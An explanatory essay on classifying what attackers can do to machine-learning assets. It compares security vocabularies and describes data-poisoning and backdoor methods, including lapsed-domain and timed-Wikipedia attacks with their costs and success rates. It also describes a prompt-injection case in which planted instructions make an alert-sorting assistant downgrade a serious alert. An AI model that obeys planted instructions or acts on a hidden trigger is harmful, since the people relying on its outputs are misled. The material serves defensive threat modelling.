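# What attackers can do to machine-learning assets beyond breaching confidentiality, integrity and availability

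## Machine-learning assets and the classic security properties

Security analysts traditionally judge an attack on stored information by whether the attacker can read the information, alter it, or keep its rightful users from it. They call anything worth protecting an asset. Machine-learning systems, which learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote, contain many assets to which these criteria apply. For some attacks on these assets, however, describing them by these criteria is correct but not very informative.

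Suppose a company is building a language model from text on the public web. Its crawler, a program that visits web pages and copies their contents, adds a page whose text an outsider chose to the company's dataset. The outsider has now changed the dataset without having permission to read it or write to it.

The company wants other people's pages, and most of them are harmless. A security problem arises when an outsider writes a page to change what the model learns.

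### From data to weights

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm gives the model examples from a dataset, compares the model's output with the output the developer wants, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. It repeats this many times. For a language model, the desired output is usually the next piece of text in the example, so ordinary web pages can serve as training data.

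In *Threat Modeling for AI*, Intel researchers Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025) write that developers of conventional software write the program's logic themselves and can protect it like any other file, whereas machine-learning developers affect the logic only indirectly, by changing the data, settings or training procedure that produce the weights. An attacker can use the same indirect routes. The researchers call the dataset the most critical and sensitive asset in the system, but they list seven other kinds: model parameters (mainly the weights), inputs, outputs, details that accompany outputs (such as confidence scores), criteria for validating or monitoring a model, validation results, and hyperparameters (settings such as the size of each adjustment during training).

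The pipeline is the chain of steps that connects these assets. It begins with collection and assembly, where software gathers raw data, discards whatever fails the selection criteria, encodes and labels the rest, and checks the resulting dataset. Training then uses the dataset to set the weights. Engineers test the trained model and often collect more data when the tests reveal a gap. After deployment, the model responds to users while the developer monitors it and gathers new data, called the retraining dataset, for a later round of training. Because the pipeline loops back in this way, text that a user types into a deployed model may help set the weights of its successor.

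Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. The effect can be broad, such as making a spam filter worse at recognising spam in general, or very narrow, as with a backdoor. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model learns in training and shows only when an input contains a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase in a message or a small mark in the corner of an image. A spam filter with a backdoor may sort mail correctly in every test its developer thinks to run, but still let through any message that contains the trigger phrase.

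### The CIA triad applied to machine learning

The classic security properties are confidentiality, integrity and availability, known as the CIA triad. An asset is confidential if only authorised people can read it, has integrity if nobody changes it without authority, and is available if authorised people can use it when they need to. These definitions apply directly to machine learning. The breaches in the following table are hypothetical examples.

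| Asset | Breach of confidentiality | Breach of integrity | Breach of availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | An intruder copies the weights file from a storage server | An employee swaps the file for a version with a backdoor | An intruder deletes every copy of the file |
| Dataset | A contractor without clearance reads the patient records in a medical training set | An intruder switches the labels on some of the images | An intruder locks the storage and demands a ransom |
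| Pipeline | An intruder reads the validation results | An intruder loosens the rule by which a filter discards bad data | Someone disables the camera that supplies the images |

The harm in the pipeline row comes mostly from what follows the initial attack. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point out that validation results record a model's biases and corner cases, which makes them an excellent guide for anyone planning to attack it. Loosening a filter doesn't alter any existing file, but it damages the next dataset that passes through the filter, and then the weights trained on that dataset.

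The outsider with the web page violates integrity, since the dataset has changed in a way that its owner would not want. The intruder who switches labels violates integrity too, but can also look through the records, choose the most useful ones to overwrite, and check afterwards that the change has taken hold. The outsider can do none of these things. A defender who knows only that integrity has failed can infer almost nothing about what each attacker could do next or how to stop them.

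### Three harms from the 1970s

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder sorted security violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification of information, and unauthorised denial of use. They credited the scheme to security specialists such as Anderson. The triad corresponds to this older list, with confidentiality, integrity and availability being the absence of the first, second and third violations respectively.

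Saltzer and Schroeder's definitions are more careful than the three-word version that later became standard. Release covers an intruder who reads a file, and they note that it sometimes extends to one who sees only the pattern in which others use the information and infers some of its content. Modification does not require the intruder to see what he has changed. Denial of use requires neither reading nor changing anything, as in their example of firing a bullet into the computer. Their definitions therefore allow for an attacker who can read, change or block the use of information without being able to do the other two.

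They even describe a job that consists largely of adding to a list without seeing it. In their airline example, a reservation agent may make bookings and may cancel a booking for any passenger whose name the agent can supply, but the airline may give the authority to print the passenger list to the boarding agent instead. One reason is to ensure that a police request for the list reaches someone senior enough to consider it.

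The 1975 definition of "unauthorised" also helps classify the outsider's page. An act is unauthorised if it goes against the wishes of the person who controls the information, whether or not it also breaks a rule the system is supposed to enforce. The outsider has broken no such rule, but if the page is poisoned, the company does not want it, so its arrival is an unauthorised modification in the full 1975 sense. An honest page that arrives by the same route is not, even though the permissions are identical, because the two pages differ in their content and in whether the company wants them.

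This is awkward for a defender, because computers can enforce permissions much more easily than they can enforce what the defender wants. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that security is a negative requirement: to show that a system prevents all unauthorised use, one has to show that one has anticipated every possible threat. A company that lists exactly who may read and write its dataset has anticipated intruders, but not outsiders who can do harm without those permissions.

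### Observing and altering

Around the same time, D. Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation were developing a mathematical model of secure computing for the US Air Force. The Bell-LaPadula model describes a computer as a set of subjects (users, or programs that act for them) and a set of objects (mostly files). Every object has a security level, which combines a classification such as Secret with a set of topics. Every subject has a clearance of the same form. A table called the access matrix records which subjects may use which objects, and how.

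The model has four modes of access. According to *Multilevel Security*, a tutorial from Michigan Technological University, its creators derived them from two yes-or-no questions: whether the subject can observe the object, and whether the subject can alter it.

| | Cannot alter | Can alter |
|---|---|---|
| **Cannot observe** | Execute | Append |
| **Can observe** | Read | Write |

A program that checks passwords at login needs to read the password file but not change it. A program that changes a password must find the right entry and replace it, so it needs write access, which in this model includes reading. The tutorial's example of append is a system log, to which a process adds a line without needing to see or erase existing ones. Execute, the least natural of the four, covers running a program without looking at its code. The tutorial reports the objection that one can hardly stop a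 running process from reading the code in its own memory.

Accounts of access modes use the term "write" differently. Landwehr, in a survey of formal security models for the US Naval Research Laboratory, calls the mode that permits both reading and writing "read-write", and defines append as the ability to write an object without reading it. Knowles's *A Discussion of Formal Models* (1985) lists the modes as read, write, read-and-write and execute, so its "write" corresponds to Landwehr's append.

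The two-by-two arrangement agrees with the reports of the period. The reasoning in *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell, 1974) depends on the same division, although Bell does not lay the modes out as a grid and remarks only that they mean roughly what their names suggest. Bell worries about a subject that takes information out of a highly classified object and puts it into a less classified one. The subject can take information out with read or write access, and put it in with append or write access. Under the rules for granting access, the system compares the subject's clearance with the object's level before it grants read or write. The rules for append and execute contain no such comparison, which makes sense only if neither mode lets the subject see anything.

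The requirements for append follow from a condition called the *-property (pronounced "star-property"). Each subject works at a current level, which may be lower than its clearance. An ordinary subject may read objects at or below its current level, write objects exactly at that level, and append to objects at or above it. Information can then move up but never down. A clerk with no clearance may therefore be able to add lines to a top-secret file that the clerk could never read.

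The model permits this deliberately, because it is designed to keep secrets from leaking and a blind addition to a secret file leaks nothing. The *-property does not address whether the addition corrupts the file, which is the concern for a training set. The theory of the 1970s therefore covered someone who alters data without observing it, but classed that person as harmless for reasons that do not apply to training data.

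### Parker's additions

In 1998 Donn B. Parker, a specialist in computer crime, tried to improve on the triad by starting from what the owner of information can lose. He proposed six attributes of information, which others named the Parkerian hexad. It keeps confidentiality, integrity and availability and adds possession (or control), authenticity and utility. Parker meant the six not to overlap, so that one could describe any breach as a loss of one or more of them.

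Possession is the most useful addition for machine learning. In a common illustration, a thief takes a sealed envelope containing a bank card and its PIN but does not open it. The PIN is still secret, but the owner has good reason to worry. Similarly, suppose a developer encrypts its model weights and keeps the key on another machine, and a thief copies the encrypted file but fails to get the key. This theft breaches none of the triad's three properties. The weights are still confidential because the thief cannot read them, and integrity and availability are intact because the developer's own copy is unchanged and loads as usual.

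The developer has nevertheless lost exclusive control of the weights. If the thief obtains the key a year later, perhaps from a careless employee, they can decrypt the stolen copy without breaking into the storage server again. The developer cannot prevent this by re-encrypting its own copy, because that does not change the thief's copy. Only the secrecy of one key and the strength of one cipher now protect the weights, whereas before the theft an attacker would also have had to obtain the file. The parallel with the envelope is imperfect because the developer still has the original, so Parker's alternative label, "control", is probably the better one for files.

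Utility is the reverse case. If a developer loses the only key to its encrypted weights, the weights remain confidential, unaltered, genuine and in the developer's possession, but the developer cannot use them. People often confuse utility with availability, partly because both kinds of loss can take time to repair, but here the developer can still fetch the file at any time.

Authenticity means that information is genuine and true to fact, whereas integrity, as Parker understood it, means that the information is whole and unimpaired. If a page of invented product reviews arrives in a dataset exactly as its author wrote it, it has integrity in this narrow sense but is not authentic.

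That comes closer to the outsider's page than anything in the triad, but it does not quite fit. A person could sign a poisoned page with their real name, fill it with true sentences, and still influence a model by choosing what to say and how often to say it. More generally, the hexad classifies losses from the owner's side, and two attackers who cause the same loss may have had very different access to the asset. Possession is a partial exception, since it covers cases where someone holds a copy without being able to read it. The Bell-LaPadula modes are a better starting point for describing what the outsider can do.

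### Why append does not describe the outsider

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues use the term "contribute" for the outsider's power to alter the dataset without observing it. They define it as writing without reading, and it is one of nine capabilities in their scheme. Although "append" also describes altering data without observing it, a separate term is justified because append is something that a system grants.

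In Bell's model, a subject requests append access by naming itself, the object and the access mode. The system refuses unless the access matrix lists append for that subject and object. Someone must already have entered that permission, and in the 1974 version only someone with write access to the directory containing the file can do so. An appender is therefore a known party with a recorded permission over a particular file.

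None of this is true of the outsider, who has no row in the access matrix, has made no request and may not know that the dataset exists. The crawler made the request, and it is authorized to add to the dataset because that is its purpose. The outsider controlled only the page that the crawler read.

Even a strict system would let this happen. Landwehr describes an operating system that designers at the University of California, Los Angeles, built around a principle they called data security. Under this principle, programs may read or modify protected objects only by explicit request, and only when the recorded permissions allow it. The crawler satisfies that principle at every step, and it also satisfies the *-property. If the public web has the lowest security level and the company's dataset a higher one, a crawler working at the lowest level may read the page and append it to the dataset,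 because the information is moving upwards.

The older literature contains a closer match than append. Landwehr reports that Bishop and Snyder distinguished transfers of authority, which they called *de jure*, from transfers of information without any new authority, which they called *de facto*. They were mainly concerned with secrets. For example, if one user copies a file and a second user reads the copy, the second user learns the contents without holding a right to the original. The outsider's text follows the same kind of path in the opposite direction, from a page that the outsider may write, through a crawler that may read it, into a dataset that the outsider may not access.

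Someone who appends to a log knows which file the new line went into and that it went in as written. The outsider has no such assurance, because the crawler may never visit the page, the selection step may discard it, and pre-processing may remove the part on which the attack depends. A log's owner who stops trusting an appender can rescind the permission, an operation that Bell's model provides for every mode of access. The company has no permission to rescind, so it has to change its own pipeline, starting with which pages the crawler fetches and what the filters discard.

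## A finer scale of what an attacker can do to an asset

A defender describing the outsider with the web page has to record separately how much of the dataset the outsider can see and what the outsider can do to it. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues provide nine terms for this. They divide confidentiality into four degrees of reading and integrity into four degrees of writing, and they keep availability as a single term. Each term applies to one attacker and one asset, so the outsider has one capability over the dataset, a different one over the weights, and perhaps none over the validation results.

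### The nine capabilities

The definitions below follow the Intel scheme, and the examples are hypothetical.

| Capability | Meaning | On weights | On a dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Read the whole asset | An intruder downloads the complete weights file | An employee opens every record |
| Partially inspect | Read some of the asset | An intruder gets one of the twelve files that together hold the weights | A labelling contractor sees the 500 images in one batch |
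| Indirectly inspect | Infer properties of the asset from its use or effects | A customer estimates the number of weights from how long the model takes to answer | A user coaxes a deployed model into repeating a passage of its training text |
| Monitor | See whether and how often others use the asset | A technician sees that servers load the file forty times a day | A network observer sees a training job fetch the dataset every Sunday |
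| Make arbitrary changes | Alter any part, without constraint | A rogue administrator edits any weight at will | An intruder on the storage server rewrites any record |
| Make limited changes | Alter only part of the asset, or alter it within constraints | An engineer can retrain one layer of the network but no others | A labelling contractor can change the labels but not the images |
| Influence | Affect the asset indirectly, usually through something related to it | Someone alters the training data, and training produces different weights | Someone loosens the validation criteria, and bad records stay in |
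| Contribute | Add data without being able to read the asset | A hospital in a joint training project submits an update without seeing the other hospitals' updates | An outsider writes a page that the crawler copies |
| Withhold | Prevent others from reaching or using the asset | A hosting company suspends the account that holds the only copy | A flood of requests stops the training job from fetching the data |

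Partial inspection gives a more certain result than indirect inspection. The contractor knows exactly what is in those 500 images, while the customer who times the model's answers can learn about the weights only if they are linked to the running time. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues give the example of an attacker who times a model as it runs and deduces its architecture, the arrangement of its layers. Programmers can prevent this by writing software whose running time does not depend on the secret. Monitoring reveals even less, but an outsider who knew that training began every Sunday would know the deadline for planting a poisoned page.

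Limited change covers two different situations. The labelling contractor lacks permission to alter the images. An intruder on the storage server may have permission to alter everything, but if staff look through the data before training, any change they would notice is useless to the intruder. The researchers class this as limited change too. The classification therefore depends on the defender's habits as well as on permissions. If the company stopped reviewing its data, the same intruder would be able to make arbitrary changes.

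The hospital example is a little strained because a weights file holds a fixed number of values, so an attacker cannot normally add more, as they could with a dataset. The example works because the researchers count updates (proposed adjustments to the weights) as model parameters. Contributing suits assets that grow as material is added, such as datasets and the prompts that users and software assemble for a language model. Machine learning has many such assets, which helps explain why the researchers call this capability "uniquely prevalent, and devastating, for AI".

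### Which capabilities imply others

An attacker who gains one capability often gains others with it. The researchers set out these implications in a grid, restated below.

| An attacker who can | can also |
|---|---|
| Make arbitrary changes | Inspect, partially inspect, indirectly inspect, make limited changes, influence, contribute, and withhold (by deleting the asset) |
| Make limited changes | Partially inspect, indirectly inspect, influence, contribute |
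| Inspect | Partially inspect, indirectly inspect |
| Partially inspect | Indirectly inspect |
| Influence | Indirectly inspect |
| Contribute | Influence and indirectly inspect, for the attacker's own data only |
| Indirectly inspect, monitor or withhold | Nothing further |

The researchers order the capabilities from strongest to weakest, but a stronger capability does not always imply the weaker ones. They rank inspection above limited change, for example, yet an attacker may be able to read a whole dataset without being able to alter it, or to alter part of it without being able to read the rest. No other capability implies monitoring, not even full control of the contents, since an attacker can rewrite a file without learning when anyone else loads it.

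Contributing ranks near the bottom of the order, even though the same researchers call it devastating, because the order reflects how much an attacker can do to the asset itself. The damage also depends on what other people then do with the asset. If a company trains a model on its dataset, an attacker's very small power over the data may become a serious problem.

These implications apply to vulnerabilities, whereas defenders record an attack under the minimum capability it requires. The backdoor shows why the two need different treatment. In the researchers' example, an image classifier screens advertisements, and an attacker wants it to pass ones it should reject. The attacker has to get a trigger pattern into training images labeled "benign" and later put the same pattern on the forbidden advertisements. Neither step is enough alone, so an attacker who poisons the data but cannot afford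 the advertising space gains nothing.

The researchers list four ways to get the trigger into the training data:

- The attacker applies it to images in a public dataset that the victim will use. This is limited change, because the alterations must escape notice.
- The attacker breaks into the victim's collection or storage system and applies it there, which is limited change for the same reason.
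- The attacker compromises the augmentation software, which makes varied copies of the images just before training. This is arbitrary change, because developers rarely keep or review those copies.
- The attacker makes new, innocent-looking images that carry the trigger and gets the victim's pipeline to collect them. This is contributing, and requires no access to anyone else's data and no foothold on the victim's machines.

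The attacker therefore needs at least the ability to contribute to the dataset. The attacker also needs to make limited changes to the images that the finished classifier receives, in order to add the trigger to an advertisement. A defender who recorded limited change as the requirement for the dataset, because two of the four methods involve it, would wrongly conclude that backdoors were impossible after securing the storage server and checking the public datasets. A defender who recorded a capability weaker than the minimum, such as monitoring, would wrongly conclude that someone who could only monitor the dataset could plant a backdoor in it.

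A defender may list too few of the capabilities that a vulnerability gives an attacker. For example, a defender who finds a flaw that permits arbitrary changes to the dataset might list only that ability. The backdoor requires the ability to contribute data, so a literal comparison would find no match, even though an attacker who can rewrite every record can also add one. Including the capabilities that the listed one implies corrects this.

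Let *C(a)* be the set of capabilities that a system's vulnerabilities give an attacker over asset *a*, together with everything those capabilities imply. Let *m(a)* be the minimum capability that an attack requires over *a*. The attack is possible if *m(a)* belongs to *C(a)* for every asset *a* it involves.

An attacker with a stronger capability than necessary usually reaches the asset by a different route, and may have to adapt the technique to that route. The minimum capability an attack requires can also fall over time. Security researchers often publish a variant of a known attack as a new attack because it requires less access. A defender who recorded the requirements two years ago may therefore be relying on minimums that are now too high.

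### From a part to the whole, and from data to weights

Attackers often control only part of an asset. The researchers treat a capability over a component as a capability over the whole asset, usually a weaker one. In their example, a dataset *D* combines *D1*, from a source that the attacker controls, with *D2*, from a trusted source. Staff inspect *D1* by hand while labelling it, so the attacker's changes have to be limited and hard to notice. The attacker can do nothing to *D2*, not even read it. The researchers conclude that the attacker can contribute to *D* as a whole.

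The same reasoning applies to prompts. A language model that can operate other software receives a description of each available tool along with the user's question. An attacker who can rewrite one of these descriptions has arbitrary control over that description but cannot see the question. This attacker can therefore contribute to the complete prompt.

Elsewhere in the same paper, the researchers write that arbitrary changes to a subset of the raw data become limited changes to the dataset. That seems to conflict with the *D1* example, where the attacker also alters a subset. The difference is probably whose records the attacker can alter. If *D1* contains only what the attacker supplied, the attacker is only adding to *D*. If *D1* also contains other people's records, which the attacker can read and overwrite, then "contribute" understates the threat and "make limited changes" is right.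 A defender applying the rule needs to know which case applies, and a diagram of data sources often won't show it.

The rule also includes the word "usually" because it has exceptions. An attacker who can set every label in a dataset but cannot alter any images has only limited change over the whole, yet still decides what the classifier learns to call each image. Attackers can also combine components, so one who gained control of both *D1* and *D2* would control the whole dataset.

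Under the other rule, an attacker who can change one asset can influence the assets that depend on it. Someone who can make arbitrary changes to a training dataset can influence the weights. Similarly, a person who controls a model's input influences its output, and a person who falsifies validation results influences the hyperparameters that engineers choose in response. An attacker can also read in the other direction, from an asset to one it depends on. Weights retain some of the training data, so a user who studies the model's behaviour can indirectly inspect a dataset that the developer never deployed.

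Together, the two rules show how an outsider who fully controls one page can influence a model's outputs. When the crawler copies the page, the outsider can contribute to the dataset. When the company trains on that dataset, the outsider gains influence over the weights, and therefore over the outputs users receive. If the page has planted a backdoor, the outsider influences only a narrow set of outputs.

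Some connections weaken an attacker's capability, but when one model's output goes directly into another model as input, the attacker can do to the input whatever they can do to the output. A common example is a guardrail, a second model that checks the first one's answers.

A weakness of the dependency rule is that it doesn't measure how much influence an attacker has. Under the rule, someone who rewrites an entire dataset has influence over the resulting weights, and so does someone who adds one page among a billion. A defender can use the rule to see that changes to the data can affect the model, but only experiments can establish how large the effect is.

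### Cases that fit badly

Contrary to the grid of implications, an attacker who can make arbitrary changes to an asset can't necessarily read it. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out in 1975 that an intruder can modify information without seeing it. For example, cloud storage services let an owner issue credentials that permit uploading but not downloading. A thief with such a credential could replace a company's whole dataset without reading a single record.

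The original records, which confidentiality was meant to protect, remain secret after the overwrite, even though the thief knows the new contents, having written them. The other capabilities do not fit either. The researchers' shorthand for contributing is "write without read", which matches what the thief did, but they define it as adding data, and the thief has destroyed the data that was there.

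The thief may find it harder than the outsider to plant a backdoor. A backdoor is useful only if the model otherwise works, which depends on the company's real data. The outsider leaves that data in place, but the thief has to supply a complete substitute that will pass the company's checks. This is feasible if the original dataset was largely public, and very difficult otherwise.

Assuming that anyone who can write to an asset can also read it does little harm when the aim is caution. The grid is meant to be conservative, so that defenders start from a full list and strike out whatever does not apply. A defender who lists data theft among this thief's options loses some time. The assumption becomes dangerous when someone infers from it that an attacker who cannot read a dataset cannot rewrite it either, and so concludes that encryption is enough to prevent tampering. A person without the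 key can still overwrite an encrypted file with rubbish, or with an older encrypted copy that will decrypt correctly.

Other entries in the grid have similar exceptions. A contractor who can only change labels has limited change but cannot add an image, although in the grid limited change implies the power to contribute. An outsider may influence a model that the company uses only internally without ever seeing anything from which to infer its contents.

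Datasets that volunteers build in public raise a different difficulty. Suppose anyone may download the dataset and submit new entries, but only the maintainers may alter existing ones. An attacker here can only add entries, like the outsider, but can also read everything, so "contribute" does not apply. The closest description is inspection plus limited change, where every change must be an addition. That is accurate but cumbersome, and it hides how closely this attacker resembles the outsider. The difficulty arises because "contribute" combines two restrictions, on seeing and on altering, and real systems can impose either one alone.

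The nine terms also don't indicate how long a change lasts. An attacker who compromises the augmentation software alters the data on its way into training but leaves the stored dataset unchanged. The researchers classify this as arbitrary change and note separately that it is transient. That note matters because an investigator could later examine the stored dataset and find nothing wrong, even though the model's weights still reflect the altered data.

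### Use without reading

The largest omission concerns people who can run a model without having access to its weights. Many companies keep the weights on their own servers and let customers' programs send requests to the model through an application programming interface (API). Each customer has a secret key that identifies them. Someone who steals a key can run the model as often as the account allows, while the weights stay on the company's server.

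Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues can describe much of this person's position by naming the neighbouring assets. In their example, an attacker with API access can make arbitrary changes to the inputs, inspect the outputs and indirectly inspect the model parameters. That describes someone who wants to reconstruct the weights well, but it works less well for a thief who has no interest in the weights and only wants to run the model at somebody else's expense or for a purpose that the company forbids. None of the nine terms covers the ability to run the model.

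The researchers seem to have felt the need for such a term. When they apply their method to a system that answers employees' questions from company documents, their table of capabilities lists "Execute" next to the language model, with jailbreaking as the example. Jailbreaking means wording a request so that a model produces something its developer tried to prevent. "Execute" also appears after "Read" and "Write" in their outline of the method, but not among the nine definitions. Bell and LaPadula's execute mode had already named this power, and it fits a remote model better than it fitted the computers of the 1970s, because a customer's request runs on a machine the customer does not control.

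An attacker who can use a model without seeing its weights or training set can still learn about the training data. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Duddu, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker could tell if men made up 45% or 55% of a training set of celebrity photographs. The attacker builds imitation models from datasets of each kind and checks which group the real model resembles. When the imitations were built independently of the real model, the attacker was right 70% of the time on average, with large variation between runs, where guessing would give 50%. When the imitations were trained on the real model's answers to queries, accuracy rose to 99%, or 98% if they had a different architecture from the original.

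How much an attacker can use a model also matters. Duddu and colleagues give a table of minimum requirements, similar to the Intel scheme's, in which testing whether a particular record was in the training data takes at least one query. Copying the model's behaviour takes more queries. A key that allows ten requests a day gives an attacker the same kind of capability as one that allows a million, but the two expose the model to different attacks.

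### Other vocabularies

Several other groups have classified what attackers can do to machine-learning systems in different ways. *SoK*, an earlier survey by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), separates three ways to interfere with training. Injection inserts new examples into the training data, modification alters the existing data, and logic corruption tampers with the learning algorithm. The distinction between injection and modification is close to the one between contributing and changing. But an attacker who injects examples may also know the existing data, and in much of the work *SoK* surveys on corrupting training examples, the attacker knows both the training set and the algorithm. Logic corruption has no exact counterpart in the Intel scheme, whose eight kinds of asset do not include the training software. An analyst using that scheme has to record the effects of the tampering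 on the data, hyperparameters or weights.

*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu et al., 2018) takes a more quantitative approach, describing attackers along the four dimensions that give FAIL its name: features, algorithm, instances and leverage. Features are the measured properties of each example, such as the words in an email, and instances are the training examples. The first three dimensions describe how much the attacker knows about the features, the algorithm and the instances, and leverage describes which features the attacker can alter. This threat model suits experiments because a researcher can vary one kind of ignorance while holding the others fixed.

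The simplest vocabulary is the access list. *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) defines a function that takes an asset and a person or program and returns none, read or write. (An alternative version returns none, user or root, where root means full control.) Someone with write access to a training file can modify or delete it. Because the function returns a single level, it cannot distinguish someone who can see the data they are changing from someone who cannot. It also cannot represent the access token held by a black-box attacker, whom Tidjon and Khomh define as knowing nothing of a model's internals. This attacker has "none" for every one of the victim's assets but uses the token to query the model, so the token has to be recorded elsewhere in the description.

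*Adversarial Machine Learning*, by the US standards agency NIST (2025), avoids that problem by listing query access as a separate capability. It also lists control over training data, the model, test inputs and source code, and limits on the attacker's choice of labels. But control over training data covers both inserting and modifying examples, so the outsider and the intruder on the storage server fall into the same category.

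*Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) defines eleven kinds of access, which follow the pipeline from sensors through raw, labelled and validation data to the model and its predictions. It separates access to the model from the ability to query it. It also separates queries that return a score for each possible answer from queries that return only the decision, which is useful because an attacker can learn more from scores. Most of the definitions mention only "access" to something, without specifying whether the attacker can read it, alter it or both.

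The survey by Duddu and colleagues describes an attacker by objective, role, capability, method of optimisation, knowledge of the model, interaction with the model and knowledge of the data. The eight roles include data owners, who supply raw data, and clients, who send queries. These roles make it easy to describe the survey's subject, two people who cooperate from different positions. The survey has no separate terms for adding data and changing it.

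Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026), in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, discuss how attackers can succeed without breaking in. Penetration testers, who attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, normally count success as unauthorised access or control. The paper describes an assistant that sorts security alerts, and an attacker who plants instructions in a document that the assistant will later retrieve. If the assistant obeys and downgrades a serious alert, the attack has succeeded without compromising any password or server. The paper calls the attacker's route an adversarial influence path, and requires that it be feasible for the attacker in question. Altering the model's weights counts for an attacker who has broken into the place that stores them, but not for an ordinary external user. The term covers many routes, from training data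 to human judgement, without grading how much control each one gives.

The following table applies each vocabulary to the outsider with the web page and the thief with the API key.

| Vocabulary | The outsider | The thief | What it cannot express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues | Contributes to the dataset | Changes inputs, inspects outputs, indirectly inspects weights | Use as a capability in itself; blind overwriting; the size of an influence |
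| Papernot and colleagues | Injection | Black-box access | Whether someone who injects data can see the rest |
| Suciu and colleagues | Knows few or no training examples; controls the features of one page | No dimension for queries | Monitoring and withholding |
| Tidjon and Khomh | "None" for every asset | "None" for every asset, plus a token | Contributing, influence and blind writing |
| NIST | Training data control | Query access | The difference between adding examples and altering them |
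| Bitton and colleagues | Raw data access | Query access, with scores or decisions | In most cases, whether access means reading or writing |
| Duddu and colleagues | Malicious data owner | Client with a given number of queries | The difference between adding examples and altering them |
| Allahbakhsh and colleagues | Influence path through training data | Influence path through prompts, if the thief makes the system fail at its purpose | Degrees of control; theft of the model's work |

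Only the Intel scheme has a term for the outsider's ability to add to an asset without seeing it. The lists from NIST and from Bitton and colleagues are better for describing the thief, because they have a direct term for the ability to use an asset without reading it. An analyst can reasonably start with the nine capabilities and add use without reading as a tenth.

These works differ in their terms as well as their categories, so both need checking when the works are combined. Duddu and colleagues call an attacker blind if they lack the correct labels for the data used to evaluate an attack. The term does not refer to whether a contributor can see the dataset. Their adaptive attacker adjusts each query based on earlier answers. They complain that machine-learning researchers use "adaptive" for an attacker who knows about the defences, and in the theory of corrupted data the word means someone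 who sees the sample before choosing what to corrupt. "Capability" also has a narrower sense in their survey, where it means only whether an attacker follows the procedure expected of their role.

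## How outsiders can add training data they cannot see

The outsider with the web page and an employee whose account permits only uploads both contribute to the company's dataset. An outsider is further restricted by having no access to the company's systems, whether through an account, a stolen password or compromised software, and no say in which records the company keeps.

Let *D* be the dataset as it would have been without the outsider, *X* the records that the outsider publishes, and *S(X)* whatever the pipeline collects from *X* and keeps. The company then trains on

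*D′ = D ∪ S(X)*

The outsider chooses *X* without seeing *D*, the pipeline determines *S*, and every record in *D* stays as it was.

Someone who publishes a dataset for others to download is in a stronger position, because they can read and rewrite any record and decide which to include. If the company trains on that dataset alone, the publisher can change the training data in any way.

An attacker inside the pipeline, for instance one who has compromised the augmentation software, can alter records that other people supplied. Ordinary computer security is meant to keep this attacker out.

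### Lapsed addresses and timed edits

Most early research on data poisoning assumed that an attacker could get bad data into a dataset, and studied the effects. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined whether an outsider could do this.

Because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, many publishers of image datasets release only a list of web addresses with captions, and anyone who wants the dataset downloads the pictures themselves. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion addresses. By the time somebody downloads the pictures, an address may serve a different one from the one the publisher saw. Domain names expire when their owners stop paying, and anyone can then register them.

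The researchers checked the domains in ten such datasets. At July 2023 prices, a buyer could have gained control of at least 0.01% of the images in each one for less than $60 a year. Expired domains had hosted a larger share of the images in older lists, with 6.5% in PubFig, from 2010, and only 0.3% in LAION-2B-en, from 2022. COYO-700M was vulnerable even on the day it came out. Its makers had taken nearly a year to compile it, so a buyer could already have bought expired domains that accounted for 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000 in total.

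To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains from each, served no images from them, and logged the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They then measured the possible effect by replacing 1,000 images, about one in every 400,000, in their own copy of LAION-400M and leaving the captions unchanged. A model trained on this copy misclassified a chosen picture in the intended way 60% of the time. In a second test, the attack made an image generator's safety filter flag a harmless picture as unsuitable more than 90% of the time.

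Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but volunteers undo most vandalism quickly. Developers generally train on complete copies of the encyclopedia that the Wikimedia Foundation releases twice a month, and a bad edit that is present when the copying software reaches an article stays in that copy permanently. The software worked through the articles in a predictable order, so Carlini and colleagues could usually estimate to within about half an hour when it would reach a given one. An edit fails if it is made after the article is copied, or so early that a volunteer removes it first. Allowing for both, they estimated that well-timed edits could have entered the copy for at least 6.5% of English articles. In other languages the figure ranged from about 1% to 25%, with a median of 8.2%. They made no edits themselves, and they expected bans and limits on rapid editing to keep a real attacker well below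 these shares.

Neither route quite fits the formula above. The buyer of a lapsed domain replaces an image that the list already included, and both the buyer and the Wikipedia editor can read the public source and make limited changes to it. If a developer combines that source with private or unpublished data, the buyer and editor can only contribute to the combined dataset. But unlike the owner of an ordinary page, they still know that the developer's pipeline will collect from that source.

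The prices and percentages are from 2022 and 2023, and publishers have since made some changes. Six of the datasets, including LAION-400M, added a cryptographic hash for each image (a short code that no longer matches if the image changes), and the most popular download program now has an option to check the hashes. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the timing weakness, but Carlini and colleagues report no fix.

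### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open dataset for training language models, and almost all the rest come from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who targets the Common Crawl data by using automated software to post comments on other people's sites. The attacker does not know which pages a crawler will visit and has no access to the developer's data, code or weights, but can run the filtering tools that some developers have made public.

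Graf and colleagues estimate the chance that a comment on a given page ends up in the training data as a product of three probabilities:

*P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)*

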